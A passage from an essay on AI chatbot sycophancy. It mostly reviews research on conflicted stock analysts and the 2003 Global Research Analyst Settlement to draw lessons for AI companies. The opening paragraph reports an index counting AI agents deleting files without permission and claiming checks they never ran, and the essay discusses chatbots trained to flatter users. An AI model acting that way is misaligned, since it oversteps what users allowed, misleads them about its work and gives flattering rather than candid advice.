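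Broader rankings are beginning to measure behaviour as well as popularity. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, and came with a public leaderboard. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index based on 90,000 sessions in which models carried out tasks for users. It counts failures such as deleting files without permission or claiming to have run checks that were never run. Arena does not include flattery among the failures it describes, but the index shows that a company built on votes can also publish data on failures that voters would miss.

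Arena is not an ideal organisation to run a sycophancy ranking, however. Constantin reports that its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, from selling detailed evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Like a credit-rating agency, it therefore earns money from companies that it ranks. There is no evidence that Arena changes scores for money, and it publishes its ranking code and part of its data. But it decides how many private tests to allow and which adjustments to show by default, and its customers have a stake in both decisions.

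An organisation with no AI companies among its customers could write new test conversations in secret and replace them after each round. ELEPHANT's questions are public, so companies can train on them, deliberately or not. The organisation could send its questions through ordinary consumer accounts, so that companies couldn't prepare a special version for the test. Klem and Peters have released software that automates this. The test would also need to include users who are right, so that a model couldn't score well by contradicting everyone.

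All this would be expensive, and it would discipline AI companies through their reputations only if customers acted on the results. Many individual users might not, because a low sycophancy score could put off people who prefer an affirming chatbot, as many of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did. Hospitals, schools and employers have better reasons to care, because they choose advisors for other people and bear some of the harm from bad advice without enjoying the flattery. Fund managers, who vote in the rankings of star stock analysts, are in a similar position.

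## Stock analysts before 2003: optimism, careers and reputation

Each year in the 1990s, the magazine *Institutional Investor* asked more than 750 fund managers and institutions to rank stock analysts, and it named the top analysts in each industry "All-Americans". The voters had money at stake and could compare an analyst's forecasts with results within months. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) reports that successful analysts at the leading firms could earn more than $15 million a year. If a public ranking can keep advisors candid, it should have done so under these conditions.

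Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers, and publish earnings forecasts and stock recommendations, usually on a five-step scale from "strong buy" to "strong sell". They rarely recommended selling. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004; revised version published in 2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that fewer than 5% of recommendations between late 1993 and 2002 fell in the two lowest categories.

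### Who paid for a favourable report

Large investors paid for research through commissions on the trades they placed with the analyst's employer. That employer was often also an investment bank, which earned underwriting fees for selling companies' new shares to investors. Companies preferred a bank whose analyst would speak well of them afterwards.

Michaely and Womack (1999) report in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* that analysts who helped to win underwriting business could receive bonuses two to four times as large as those of other analysts. In surveys of executives who had taken their companies public in the 1990s, about 75% said that the bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst had been key to their choice of underwriter. In 1992 the Wall Street Journal reported a Morgan Stanley memo that set out the policy that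 "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

In April 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, published internal e-mails in which analysts at the broker Merrill Lynch disparaged internet shares that the firm was recommending to the public. The scandal helped bring about the reforms of 2002 and 2003, which were meant to separate research from banking.

Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, point out that the pressure extended to companies that were not yet clients. In Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data, analysts gave their most favourable recommendations to companies for which their banks would underwrite a share sale within the next two years. More than 85% of these recommendations were "buy" or "strong buy".

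Analysts had reasons to be optimistic even if their employer did no underwriting. They relied on companies' managers for information, and managers could withhold it from critics. Ke and Yu (2006) concluded that analysts biased their earnings forecasts to get better access to managers, whether or not the broker had a banking business. Optimism also encouraged trading, because a "buy" may interest any investor while a "sell" mostly concerns people who already own the shares. Lehmer, Lourie and Shanthikumar (2019), in *Broker Trading Volume*, found that brokers handled more trades when their analysts' forecasts were more optimistic, but also when the forecasts were more accurate.

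Most of this bias came from analysts pleasing whoever paid them, but some of the pressure came from the people who received the advice. Malmendier and Shanthikumar note that fund managers sometimes pushed analysts to keep a favourable recommendation on shares the fund already held, so even professionals with money at stake did not always want candid advice.

### Advice from the bank that sold the shares

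Michaely and Womack studied 391 American companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991. Each company's underwriter had examined it closely before the sale, so the underwriter's analyst might have known more than outsiders did. If so, shares that the underwriter's analyst recommended should have done better than shares other analysts recommended. They should have done worse if the analyst was helping a client.

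Regulations kept underwriters from commenting on a new share's value for its first 25 days. In the first two months after the sale, the underwriters' analysts issued 75 "buy" recommendations and analysts at other brokers issued 50. The table shows average returns for all 214 "buy" recommendations from the first year, relative to companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analyst said "buy" | Another broker's analyst said "buy" |
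|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| From the recommendation to three months later | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| From the recommendation to a year later | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is when a client would most want help. Investors seem to have been somewhat sceptical, since prices rose less after an underwriter's recommendation than after another analyst's, although that difference could be due to chance. A year later, the shares recommended by underwriters' analysts had done 18 percentage points worse than those recommended by others, so investors had not been sceptical enough. Allowing for company size, timing and industry reduced the gap to about 15 points.

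Perhaps the banks with the most underwriting business simply had worse analysts. To check this, Michaely and Womack compared each bank with itself. At 12 of 14 banks, the shares of companies that the bank had not taken public did better after its "buy" recommendations than its own clients' shares did. If each bank had been equally likely to come out either way, a result at least this lopsided would have had a probability of:

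(91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.6%

So the same banks gave better advice when they had no client to please.

### Honest enthusiasm

Analysts may still have believed what they wrote. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and three banks honestly value it at $80 million, $100 million and $120 million. The company hires the third bank, whose analyst then sincerely recommends the shares. The recommendation is too favourable because the company chose the bank with the highest valuation. Analysts may also have grown attached to companies they had helped to bring to market, and so thought too highly of them.

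Michaely and Womack showed their results to professionals and asked which explanation they believed. All 13 investment managers who replied, and 10 of the 13 investment bankers, chose conflict of interest over honest overvaluation. The bankers' answers are stronger evidence because they reflected badly on their own industry, but the poll covered 26 people and asked about other people's motives.

In *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) tested whether analysts' optimism was sincere by comparing their recommendations with their earnings forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. The company's managers, however, would like a glowing recommendation and a forecast low enough to beat. Among analysts whose banks had underwritten the company's shares, those with the most positive recommendations made the most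 negative earnings forecasts. They were also more likely than other analysts to lower their forecasts just before the company announced its earnings. Other analysts' recommendations and forecasts did not diverge like this. Sincere optimism cannot easily explain the pattern, although analysts varied a great deal.

Another objection is that optimism may not have brought in business. *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues, 2005) cites work by Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, who found that unduly favourable recommendations did not raise a bank's chances of managing a company's next share or bond sale. This counts against the idea that companies pick the bank that honestly likes them most, but it also leaves unclear why banks would tolerate biased research that won them no business.

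Banks may have been wrong about what won clients. Alternatively, because almost every analyst was favourable, praise may have given no bank an advantage, even though open criticism would have lost a bank the client. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1996 that analysts' attitudes towards AT&T had been a major factor when the company chose a bank to sell shares in its subsidiary Lucent. AI companies could be in a similar position, each keeping its model agreeable for fear of losing users, even though making it more agreeable would gain none. Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra sycophancy did not make a chatbot more popular is consistent with that.

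*Conflict or Credibility* goes further and argues that conflicted research was good for the market. Securities law made it risky for a company to publicise good inside information, but a favourable report from its bank's analyst could convey it credibly. This is hard to reconcile with Michaely and Womack's results, because shares with good news behind them should not have trailed the market over the following year.

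The dispute over analysts' sincerity matters less for AI advisors, because flattery misleads the user whether or not anyone intended it. A company that releases whichever model users like best, as OpenAI did with HH, resembles the business that hired the most enthusiastic bank.

### How optimism helped careers

Hong and Kubik studied which analysts got ahead, using the forecasts of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. They tracked moves between brokers by analysts with at least three years' experience, and treated the ten brokers with the most All-Americans each year as high-status. In a typical year, 2.7% of analysts at other brokers moved up to one of these ten, and 7.8% of analysts at the ten moved down.

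To measure accuracy fairly, Hong and Kubik ranked analysts against others who covered the same company:

score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

An analyst who came third out of nine would score 75. Each analyst's overall score was the average of these scores over all the companies the analyst covered for three years. The measure of optimism was how often an analyst's forecast was higher than the average of the other analysts' forecasts.

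The most accurate tenth of analysts were about 41% more likely than others to move up, which would raise the yearly chance from 2.7% to about 3.9%. The least accurate tenth were 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were about 90% more likely to move up, which would raise the chance to about 5.2%, and 38% less likely to move down. Brokers seem to have rewarded optimism, but extreme pessimism had no significant effect on moves in either direction.

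Forecasts were too high on average, so analysts who forecast even higher tended to be less accurate. The most plausible reason for rewarding optimists anyway is that they helped to sell shares. But Hong and Kubik could not observe pay, and some optimistic analysts may have been promoted for persuasiveness, industry contacts or other skills that often go with optimism.

Inaccuracy hurt analysts' careers less when promoting shares was more lucrative. Before 1996, being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by about eight percentage points. From 1996 to 2000, during the boom in technology shares, it raised the chance by less than five. Inaccuracy also mattered less for analysts who covered more of their own bank's underwriting clients.

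According to press accounts that Hong and Kubik cite, for example, Merrill Lynch analyst Jonathan Cohen valued technology shares with conventional models and could not accept managers' projections. After he left, Merrill hired Henry Blodget, a history graduate who was happy to accept them. When the internet shares Blodget had championed collapsed, Merrill assigned him to cover Microsoft, one of the most coveted jobs in the field.

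### Investors who discounted the advice

An investor who knows that analysts exaggerate can mentally lower every recommendation by a step. Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether people did this by looking at trades on the New York Stock Exchange. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions, cut-offs that they based on an earlier sample in which researchers knew who the traders were. For each group they calculated:

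trade imbalance = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

A trade counted as a buy if the buyer, rather than the seller, wanted it done immediately. They then compared the imbalance between buys and sells after a recommendation with its usual level for the same share and year.

| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong buy" from an unaffiliated analyst | Bought | Bought |
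| "Strong buy" from an underwriter's analyst | Did not buy more than usual | Bought |
| "Buy" | Did not buy more than usual | Bought |
| "Hold" | Sold | No unusual trading |

Large traders behaved as if "buy" meant "hold" and "hold" meant "sell", and they discounted recommendations further when the analyst worked for an underwriter. Small traders followed recommendations literally and did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Portfolios that literally followed the recommendations of either group of analysts did worse than the market.

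Finding out which bank sold a company's shares takes some effort, so small investors might have missed the affiliation without being naive. But they also failed to allow for the optimism of analysts in general, although anyone could see how rare a "sell" was. Some brokers never underwrote anything and were easy to recognise as independent. Their recommendations were the least inflated, but small investors did not respond to them any differently.

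The market therefore offered better advice, but small investors did not seek it out. Malmendier and Shanthikumar observe that this makes independent research hard to sell. If customers trust a bank's analyst just as much, an independent broker bears the cost of candour without gaining extra business.

### What restrained analysts

Fund managers could discount a bad recommendation, but they also voted in the annual analyst ranking and decided which brokers got their commissions. Ljungqvist and colleagues therefore expected analysts to be more careful about companies that institutions owned. They studied 6,337 companies between 1994 and 2000 and compared each recommendation from a large bank with the median recommendation for the same company.

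Recommendations were more favourable when the analyst's bank had recently underwritten the company's shares or bonds, and when it had a large brokerage business. They were less favourable when institutions owned more of the company. Analysts recommended a company more strongly than the median about 24% of the time. If institutional ownership fell by one standard deviation, that figure rose to about 30%. The same analyst was more cautious, and forecast earnings more accurately, for companies in which institutions owned more of the shares. After a steep fall in the share price, analysts revised their recommendations sooner for companies that institutions were watching.

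The comparison was among analysts of the same company, so it could not detect optimism they all shared. Institutions also choose what to own, so some of the pattern may reflect the kinds of company they prefer. Still, the restraint seemed to depend on the voters' power. In one version of the analysis, shares held by the 100 largest institutions had more than twice the effect of shares held by smaller ones.

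Fang and Yasuda (2009), in *The Effectiveness of Reputation as a Disciplinary Mechanism in Sell-Side Research*, distinguished an analyst's reputation from the bank's. Both were associated with better earnings forecasts overall. But as conflicts of interest became more severe, forecasts by ordinary analysts at top banks got worse relative to those of their peers, while forecasts by All-Americans at the same banks got better. Fang and Yasuda concluded that personal reputation disciplined analysts, but the bank's reputation alone did not.

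One likely reason is that analysts keep their reputations when they change employers. Lehmer and colleagues found that analysts who changed brokers brought trading business with them. A star therefore has more to lose by pleasing a banker than an unknown analyst at a famous bank, who mostly risks the bank's reputation.

The ranking also identified analysts whose advice was worth having. In *Are Stars’ Opinions Worth More?*, Fang and Yasuda (2013) found that All-Americans' recommendations earned investors who got them early up to 0.6% a month more than other analysts' did, or about 7% a year. All-Americans had this advantage before they won the title, so voters had not merely rewarded fame. But Hong and Kubik found that the title partly protected analysts from the consequences of error. Poor accuracy raised an ordinary analyst's chance of moving down by about five percentage points, but an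 All-American's by less than two.

### Losing a competitor

The effect of competition is harder to measure, because analysts choose which companies to cover. A company with exciting prospects attracts many analysts, and they all tend to be optimistic about it. Anyone who compared popular companies with neglected ones might therefore conclude that competition causes optimism even if it doesn't.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, got round this by studying mergers between brokers. Suppose two brokers each employ an analyst who covers the same oil companies. After the brokers merge, the new firm needs only one of the analysts and lets the other go. Economists call this a natural experiment because the oil companies lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to their own prospects, almost as if one had been removed at random.

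Optimism might have changed that year anyway, so Hong and Kacperczyk compared companies that both brokers had covered with a control group of similar companies:

effect = (change in optimism at the affected companies) − (change in optimism at the control companies)

As a hypothetical example, forecasts might go from 3% to 5% too high for the affected companies and from 3% to 4% too high for the control group. Losing an analyst would then account for one percentage point of the affected companies' increase.

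In the real data, the affected companies lost coverage and the remaining forecasts became more optimistic over the following year. The effect was larger than a simple comparison of companies would suggest, and strongest where few analysts had covered the company to begin with. So a second or third analyst seems to matter a good deal more than a twentieth. (Studies of credit ratings have found the opposite, with more competition making ratings worse.)

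Malmendier and Shanthikumar's 2004 paper seems to contradict this, because underwriters' analysts inflated their recommendations more when more analysts covered the company. That result doesn't come from a natural experiment, so it may only show that exciting companies attract both more analysts and more inflated recommendations. The type of advice may also matter. Anyone can check an earnings forecast against the company's accounts, and a rival's lower forecast makes an inflated one look foolish. A "buy" recommendation has no such definite test, because its author can always say that the shares need more time.

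If that is the reason, the analysts' record supports Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory that competition works by exposing errors.

### Harder conditions for AI advisors

Analysts' forecasts were far easier to check against outcomes than most AI advice is. Companies published their earnings every quarter, and Hong and Kubik could score thousands of analysts from records that brokers had supplied. Even so, optimism helped analysts' careers. Concern for reputation is likely to restrain AI advisors even less on personal matters, although the temptation to flatter may also be weaker, since no single user is worth nearly as much as an underwriting fee.

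The institutions that restrained analysts also protected small investors who had never voted in a ranking. An analyst published one recommendation for everyone, so caution meant for a pension fund reached them too. A chatbot's replies are private, so if hospitals and law firms demanded candour from an AI company, it could give them a candid version and leave the consumer product unchanged. Something similar may have happened among analysts. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites research suggesting that analysts issue overly optimistic recommendations to the public while giving useful information to a small circle of fund managers.

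AI advisors have no equivalent of the star analyst, either. A model can't resign and take its followers to a competitor, and its reputation belongs to the company that trains it. That makes the company's reputation more like a bank's, which Fang and Yasuda found was not enough by itself.

Discounting is the habit that users could most easily borrow from large investors, but they would need to know how often a chatbot approves of bad ideas. Suppose that tests showed it endorsing 90% of sound plans and 70% of unsound ones. A user who thinks her plan has an even chance of being sound should then update as follows:

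after approval: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 56%

after criticism: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 25%

She learns almost nothing from the approval, but the criticism should worry her, much as a "hold" made large investors sell. Individual users see only the replies to their own questions, so they can't work out these rates and would depend on someone to publish them. Even publishing them might not be enough, since small investors kept taking "buy" literally although financial websites showed them how analysts' recommendations were distributed.

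## The 2003 settlement on analyst research: its effects and its end

Small investors did not allow for bias in analysts' advice, so American regulators tried to change the advice. In April 2003 ten large investment banks agreed to pay a total of about $1.4 billion and to separate their analysts from their bankers. Two more accepted much the same terms in August 2004. NASAA's *Deutsche Bank Securities Inc. and Thomas Weisel Partners LLC Settle Enforcement Actions* (2004), an announcement from the association of state regulators, puts their payments at $87.5 million and $12.5 million. The Global Research Analyst Settlement, as regulators called it, remained in force in some form for more than 20 years. Because it imposed several remedies on the same banks at once, it is hard to tell which remedies worked.

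### What the banks agreed to

Some of the most damaging evidence came from analysts' own e-mails. Donaldson (2003), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, described one to the US Senate in *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*. On the day that Salomon Smith Barney published a "buy" rating for a company, the bank's analyst Jack Grubman e-mailed two colleagues that the company was a "pig" and deserved an "underperform". Grubman paid $15 million and Merrill Lynch's Henry Blodget paid $4 million, and regulators barred both from the industry for life. The two men and the banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

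The banks paid $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in surrendered profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million.

Donaldson thought the changes inside the banks might matter more than the money. Each bank had to put its analysts and bankers in physically separate departments and limit contact between them. Bankers could no longer evaluate analysts or choose which companies the analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help win banking clients. An analyst's pay could not depend on banking revenue, even indirectly, and had to depend in significant part on the quality and accuracy of the analyst's research.

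The settlement also gave investors more information. Each bank had to warn on the first page of every research report that it did business with the companies it covered. Each quarter it had to publish every analyst's ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, which Donaldson expected other firms to turn into report cards on the analysts. For five years each bank had to offer customers research from at least three independent firms, selected by an outside consultant.

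Other rules came in at about the same time. In May 2002 the New York Stock Exchange and NASD, which supervised brokers, had introduced industry-wide rules on analysts' conflicts of interest. Regulation FD, in force since October 2000, barred companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before releasing it to the public, so analysts had less to gain from staying on good terms with managers.

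The industry rules overlapped with the settlement but were looser in several ways. The table's details come from Donaldson and *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

| | The twelve settlement banks | All brokers, under the industry rules |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' pay | No direct or indirect link to banking revenue | At first, only a ban on pay for specific banking deals |
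| Bankers' influence | Separate departments and a firewall | Bankers could not supervise analysts or approve reports |
| Helping to win clients | Banned by the settlement | Pitches banned in 2003, investor road shows in 2005 |
| Disclosure | Conflicts, plus each analyst's past ratings and forecasts | Conflicts |
| Outside checks | Routine examinations and an independent monitor | Routine examinations |

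### Fewer "buys"

Analysts did become less enthusiastic. GAO reports that a 2006 paper by Barber and three colleagues found 35 "buy" recommendations for every "sell" at the peak of the boom, but only three for every "sell" by June 2003. Their data covered 438,000 recommendations from 463 banks and brokers, according to University of Michigan News' *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*.

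The reforms cannot have caused the whole change, because the share of "buys" began to fall in mid-2000, almost two years before the first new analyst rules. Technology shares had crashed by then, and an honest analyst would have recommended fewer of them anyway. However, once the new NASD rule took effect, "buys" fell more steeply at the banks in the settlement than elsewhere, which a general loss of optimism alone would not explain.

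Comparing countries is another way to account for market conditions. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) studied analysts whose banks were involved in a merger or takeover. Over the 180 days around the announcement, their optimism fell significantly more in the United States than in other countries. The results for the 90 days before the announcement were mixed.

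Five of the six studies GAO reviewed on analysts' optimism found that analysts were more cautious after the reforms. It was less clear whether their advice had become more useful. Only one of three studies found that following recommendations had become more profitable, and only one of four found that investors reacted to them more strongly.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) help to explain this in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*. They found that many brokers replaced their five-step rating scale with a three-step one. Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative to investors, but neutral and unfavourable ratings became more common, so a "hold" or "sell" was less surprising.

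This can happen without analysts getting any better at their jobs. An analyst who recommended 90% of good shares and 70% of bad ones would be like the chatbot in the earlier example, whose approval meant a 56% chance that a plan was sound and whose criticism meant 25%. Suppose the analyst becomes stricter, and recommends 60% of the good shares and 40% of the bad. If half of all shares are good, the chances are now:

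after "buy": 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%

after anything less: 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 40%

A "buy" rating has become a little more informative, but a critical one has become much less so. The analyst still recommends good shares 20 percentage points more often than bad ones. Reformers who counted only "buy" ratings would have mistaken this for a large improvement. The same could happen with a chatbot that learned to criticise more plans without learning which ones deserved it.

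### The twelve banks and their competitors

The industry rules covered everyone, but the settlement covered only twelve banks, so researchers could study what the settlement added. Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller compared the twelve with other banks between 1998 and 2009 in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (2017). Like Ljungqvist and colleagues, they measured each recommendation against the median for the same share. They then checked whether recommendations were higher by this measure when the analyst's bank did business with the company. Earlier researchers had mostly counted only banks that sold a company's shares, but this study also included banks that sold its bonds or advised it on mergers.

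Before the settlement, analysts in both groups favoured their banks' clients. Larocque (2017), summarising the study, reports that this bias then fell by as much as 81% at the twelve banks and disappeared by the end of the period. The bias remained strong at other banks, where analysts still gave clients more favourable ratings and fewer unfavourable ones. Larocque concludes that the industry-wide rules were "largely ineffective" at large banks outside the settlement.

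This is the best evidence that the settlement itself made a difference, since both groups faced the same falling market and the same industry rules. It is weaker than a randomised experiment because regulators did not pick the twelve banks at random, and those banks may have differed from the others in other ways. A comparison with the median also does not detect optimism that all analysts share.

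Kadan and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion about the industry as a whole. According to GAO, they compared the period before September 2002 with the period from then until the end of 2004 and found that analysts had largely lost their tendency to give "buys" to companies their employers had underwritten. These analysts were still less likely than others to issue a "hold" or a "sell". The two studies' findings may differ partly because Corwin and colleagues counted more kinds of banking business and followed the banks for five more years.

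### Separation, pay, disclosure or fear

Disclosing conflicts of interest cannot have been enough, because banks outside the settlement also had to disclose them and their analysts remained biased. The effect of the published track records is harder to judge, since only the twelve banks in the settlement had to produce them. But the records would have worked mainly by influencing customers, and small investors had previously paid little attention to information about analysts.

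The duty to offer independent research probably did little to change what the banks' own analysts wrote. The idea had some merit. *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) found that the independent firms' "buy" recommendations beat the banks' by 0.031 percentage points a day between 1996 and mid-2003, or almost eight percentage points a year. But public figures on how many customers read the research the settlement paid for, let alone acted on it, are hard to find. The duty expired for most of the banks in July 2009.

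The independence of outside analysts was also hard to guarantee. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short* reported doubts that they would criticise shares a bank was selling if they might lose the next contract for it. Some of the banks had already paid outsiders for research that looked objective but was meant to help their underwriting business. This is why the settlement had a consultant choose the research supplier.

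That leaves the rules on pay and separation, and the threat of punishment. The pay rules had some effect. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* cites research finding that an exceptionally large number of star analysts left the profession as banks changed how they paid analysts. Between 2005 and 2010, the brokers' regulator brought five cases against firms outside the settlement over conflicts between research and banking, and in three of them bankers had still influenced analysts' pay.

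Larocque attributes the results to deterrence, arguing that the investigation and penalties made biased research more expensive for the twelve banks, while the others had less to fear. But the twelve banks also had stricter rules and an outside monitor, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from fear of another fine and how much from the firewall.

At the twelve banks, the remaining bias came from analysts hired before the settlement. Those hired afterwards showed none, although both groups worked behind the same firewall and under the same pay rules. At the other banks, both earlier and later hires were biased. Larocque suggests that the twelve banks had changed their culture, hiring or training. Habit and friendships with the managers they covered may also explain some of the earlier hires' bias.

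GAO's interviews suggest how a rule can change a culture. Consumer and investor groups pointed out that analysts and bankers could still talk outside the office. Two of the independent monitors agreed, but their reports suggested that physically separating the two groups reinforced the idea that they were not supposed to talk.

Separation and the threat of punishment probably depended on each other. Regulators can rarely prove that an analyst's "buy" was insincere unless he writes an e-mail like Grubman's. They can much more easily prove that a banker attended a meeting or helped to set a bonus. Separation made that kind of involvement a breach, and the penalties gave banks a reason to avoid it.

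Even so, good compliance did not guarantee good advice. Examiners found shortcomings in eight of 36 inspections of the twelve banks between 2005 and 2010, mostly in disclosures. The most serious was probably a firewall that failed for nearly nine months to block electronic messages between analysts and bankers. GAO's interviewees also noted that analysts' pay could still depend on a bank's overall profits, much of which came from investment banking.

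### New favourites and lost coverage

The settlement blocked one source of bias but left others. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who covered other banks and might one day want to work for them. Their first forecast of the year for a likely future employer was relatively optimistic, and their last was relatively pessimistic, which would make it easier for the bank to beat. The analysts did not show this pattern for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

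Analysts also found a new way to praise shares, the "top pick" label, which marked their favourites among the shares they rated "buy". *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?*, by Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues, found that analysts used the label extensively after the settlement and that it was informative, since a portfolio of top picks earned 17.6% a year more than expected for its risk. But the label was also open to the old conflicts of interest. *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, an Institutional Investor article on such a study, reported that the better recommendations had helped institutions but that it had been "a different story" for retail investors.

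Critics of the settlement worried more about companies that no longer received any coverage. SEC commissioner Uyeda (2025) argued in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* that it was no coincidence that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, especially on small and medium-sized companies. A link is plausible because banking fees had helped pay for research, and the settlement stopped banks from basing research budgets on those fees.

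But Uyeda cites no study that isolates the settlement's effect, and he mentions other pressures in his statement, including European and British rules on how fund managers pay for research. If the settlement was the main cause, coverage of small companies should have fallen more at the twelve banks than at similar banks that were not part of it. A good study would compare the two groups, as Corwin and colleagues did for bias.

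Hong and Kacperczyk found that when a company lost an analyst, the remaining forecasts became more optimistic, especially if few analysts had covered it. A reform that made each analyst more honest but led many to stop covering small companies could therefore undo part of its own benefit. Some of the research that replaced the lost coverage was not independent either. IR Impact reported in *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) that research paid for by the companies it covered flourished after the settlement, as did independent research firms.

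### How the settlement ended

The settlement was written in the expectation that rules for the whole industry would replace it. The banks first tried to end it in 2010. According to Posner, a lawyer who wrote about the case, the SEC agreed to remove only some of the restrictions, and the court approved those changes that March. In 2012 GAO recommended that the SEC assess whether to extend the remaining terms to all firms, because investors' protection depended on which bank had written the research.

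In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), NASD's successor, introduced Rule 2241. Under it, bankers cannot review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts cannot solicit banking business. Firms must set up barriers "reasonably designed" to protect analysts from bankers, but can largely decide how to do so.

The banks filed new motions in June and December 2025. On 5 December the SEC (2025) agreed to end the remaining obligations, subject to the court's approval. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, writes in the article *Time to Move On* that the court has since approved.

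Cook's argument for ending the settlement is that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 other firms and more kinds of conflict, while the settlement bound only what remained of the original twelve. He points to a proposed share sale in 2014, when analysts at banks inside and outside the settlement improperly helped to solicit the same business. The settlement had not stopped them, and FINRA punished both groups under its own rules. (Those rules had not stopped them either.)

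The law firm Ropes & Gray describes some contacts that the settlement barred but the banks considered harmless. A banker could not ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public call, listen silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers, or tell an analyst that a client wanted an introduction. Compliance staff often had to chaperone the conversations that were allowed. Complying for twenty years must have cost a good deal, though nobody in the debate seems to have published a figure.

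Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, argued the opposite in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025, under a headline warning that the change might make analysts corrupt again. According to Cook, Levitt was especially concerned about losing the chaperones. Corwin and colleagues' results give his fear some support, since flexible rules for everyone failed at large banks while the strict settlement worked. But their data end in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, which is stronger than the original industry rules, so they cannot show how well the new rule works.

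Cook also says that regulators brought none of their later research cases under the settlement. The settlement may have become redundant, but there would also have been few cases if banks were afraid to violate it. FINRA wrote Rule 2241, so its chief executive is not a neutral judge of whether that rule is enough.

Lofchie goes further in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, arguing that regulators should cut back or abolish the rules on how banks pay analysts, because such rules discourage research. That would remove one of the restrictions most likely to have reduced bias.

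The end of the settlement gives researchers a chance to resolve the argument, though they will need several years of analysts' recommendations to do so. If analysts at the former settlement banks begin to favour clients again while those at other banks do not change, the old restrictions were still having an effect. If nothing changes, either Rule 2241 is sufficient or the banks' new habits have outlasted the rules that produced them.

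### A firewall inside an AI company

No regulator seems to have required a similar separation at an AI company, so its likely effects can only be inferred. The nearest equivalent would bar growth teams from deciding how a model behaves. The staff who set the model's behaviour would have their own budget, and their bonuses and promotions would not depend on how many people used the product. They could block a release, and managers responsible for the number of daily users could not overrule them. Such a rule might have stopped HH, since the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had doubts about it before its release.

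But separating people would not be enough, because users' approval also reaches a model through its training data. A banker had to speak to an analyst or influence his pay to change a report, whereas a thumbs-up can change a model's behaviour without the growth team speaking to anyone. The firewall would therefore also have to cover data, for instance by keeping ratings and return visits out of the reward signals that affect how readily a model agrees with people.

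A complete ban on passing on user feedback would discard useful information, since a thumbs-down may mean that the code did not run or that the reply was in the wrong language. It would be like forbidding a banker to ask for dial-in details. A company could instead have an independent team sort the feedback first, passing on reports of errors that someone can verify and holding back approval of advice that nobody can check. Sorting the feedback would take judgment, and the growth team would have an interest in the result.

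Even with a firewall, an AI company funded by subscriptions would depend on pleasing its users. But analysts' pay continued to depend on their banks' overall profits after the settlement, and bias at the twelve banks fell anyway. A partial separation may therefore be worth having.

An AI company could adopt all this voluntarily. But the other large banks had binding rules and regular inspections, and their analysts still favoured clients. A firewall that a company designed itself, and could remove when growth slowed, would probably achieve less. An outside monitor could at least check who approved each release and which signals were used in training, which is far easier than proving that a particular reply was flattery.

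## Credit raters, car inspectors and factory auditors chosen by those they judge

An outside monitor is of little use if the company it checks can replace it with a more lenient one. Companies that sell bonds, drivers whose cars need an emissions test and factories that need a pollution audit have all had some power to choose who judges them. Economists have studied what happened when such judges faced more competition, and in the Indian state of Gujarat they ran an experiment that took the choice of auditor away from the factories.

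### Credit ratings and the right to refuse them

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch use a scale from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default, and Moody's uses a similar one. Bonds rated BBB− or better count as investment grade. Regulations stop some pension funds and insurers from buying anything lower, so a company rated just below investment grade may have to pay more interest.

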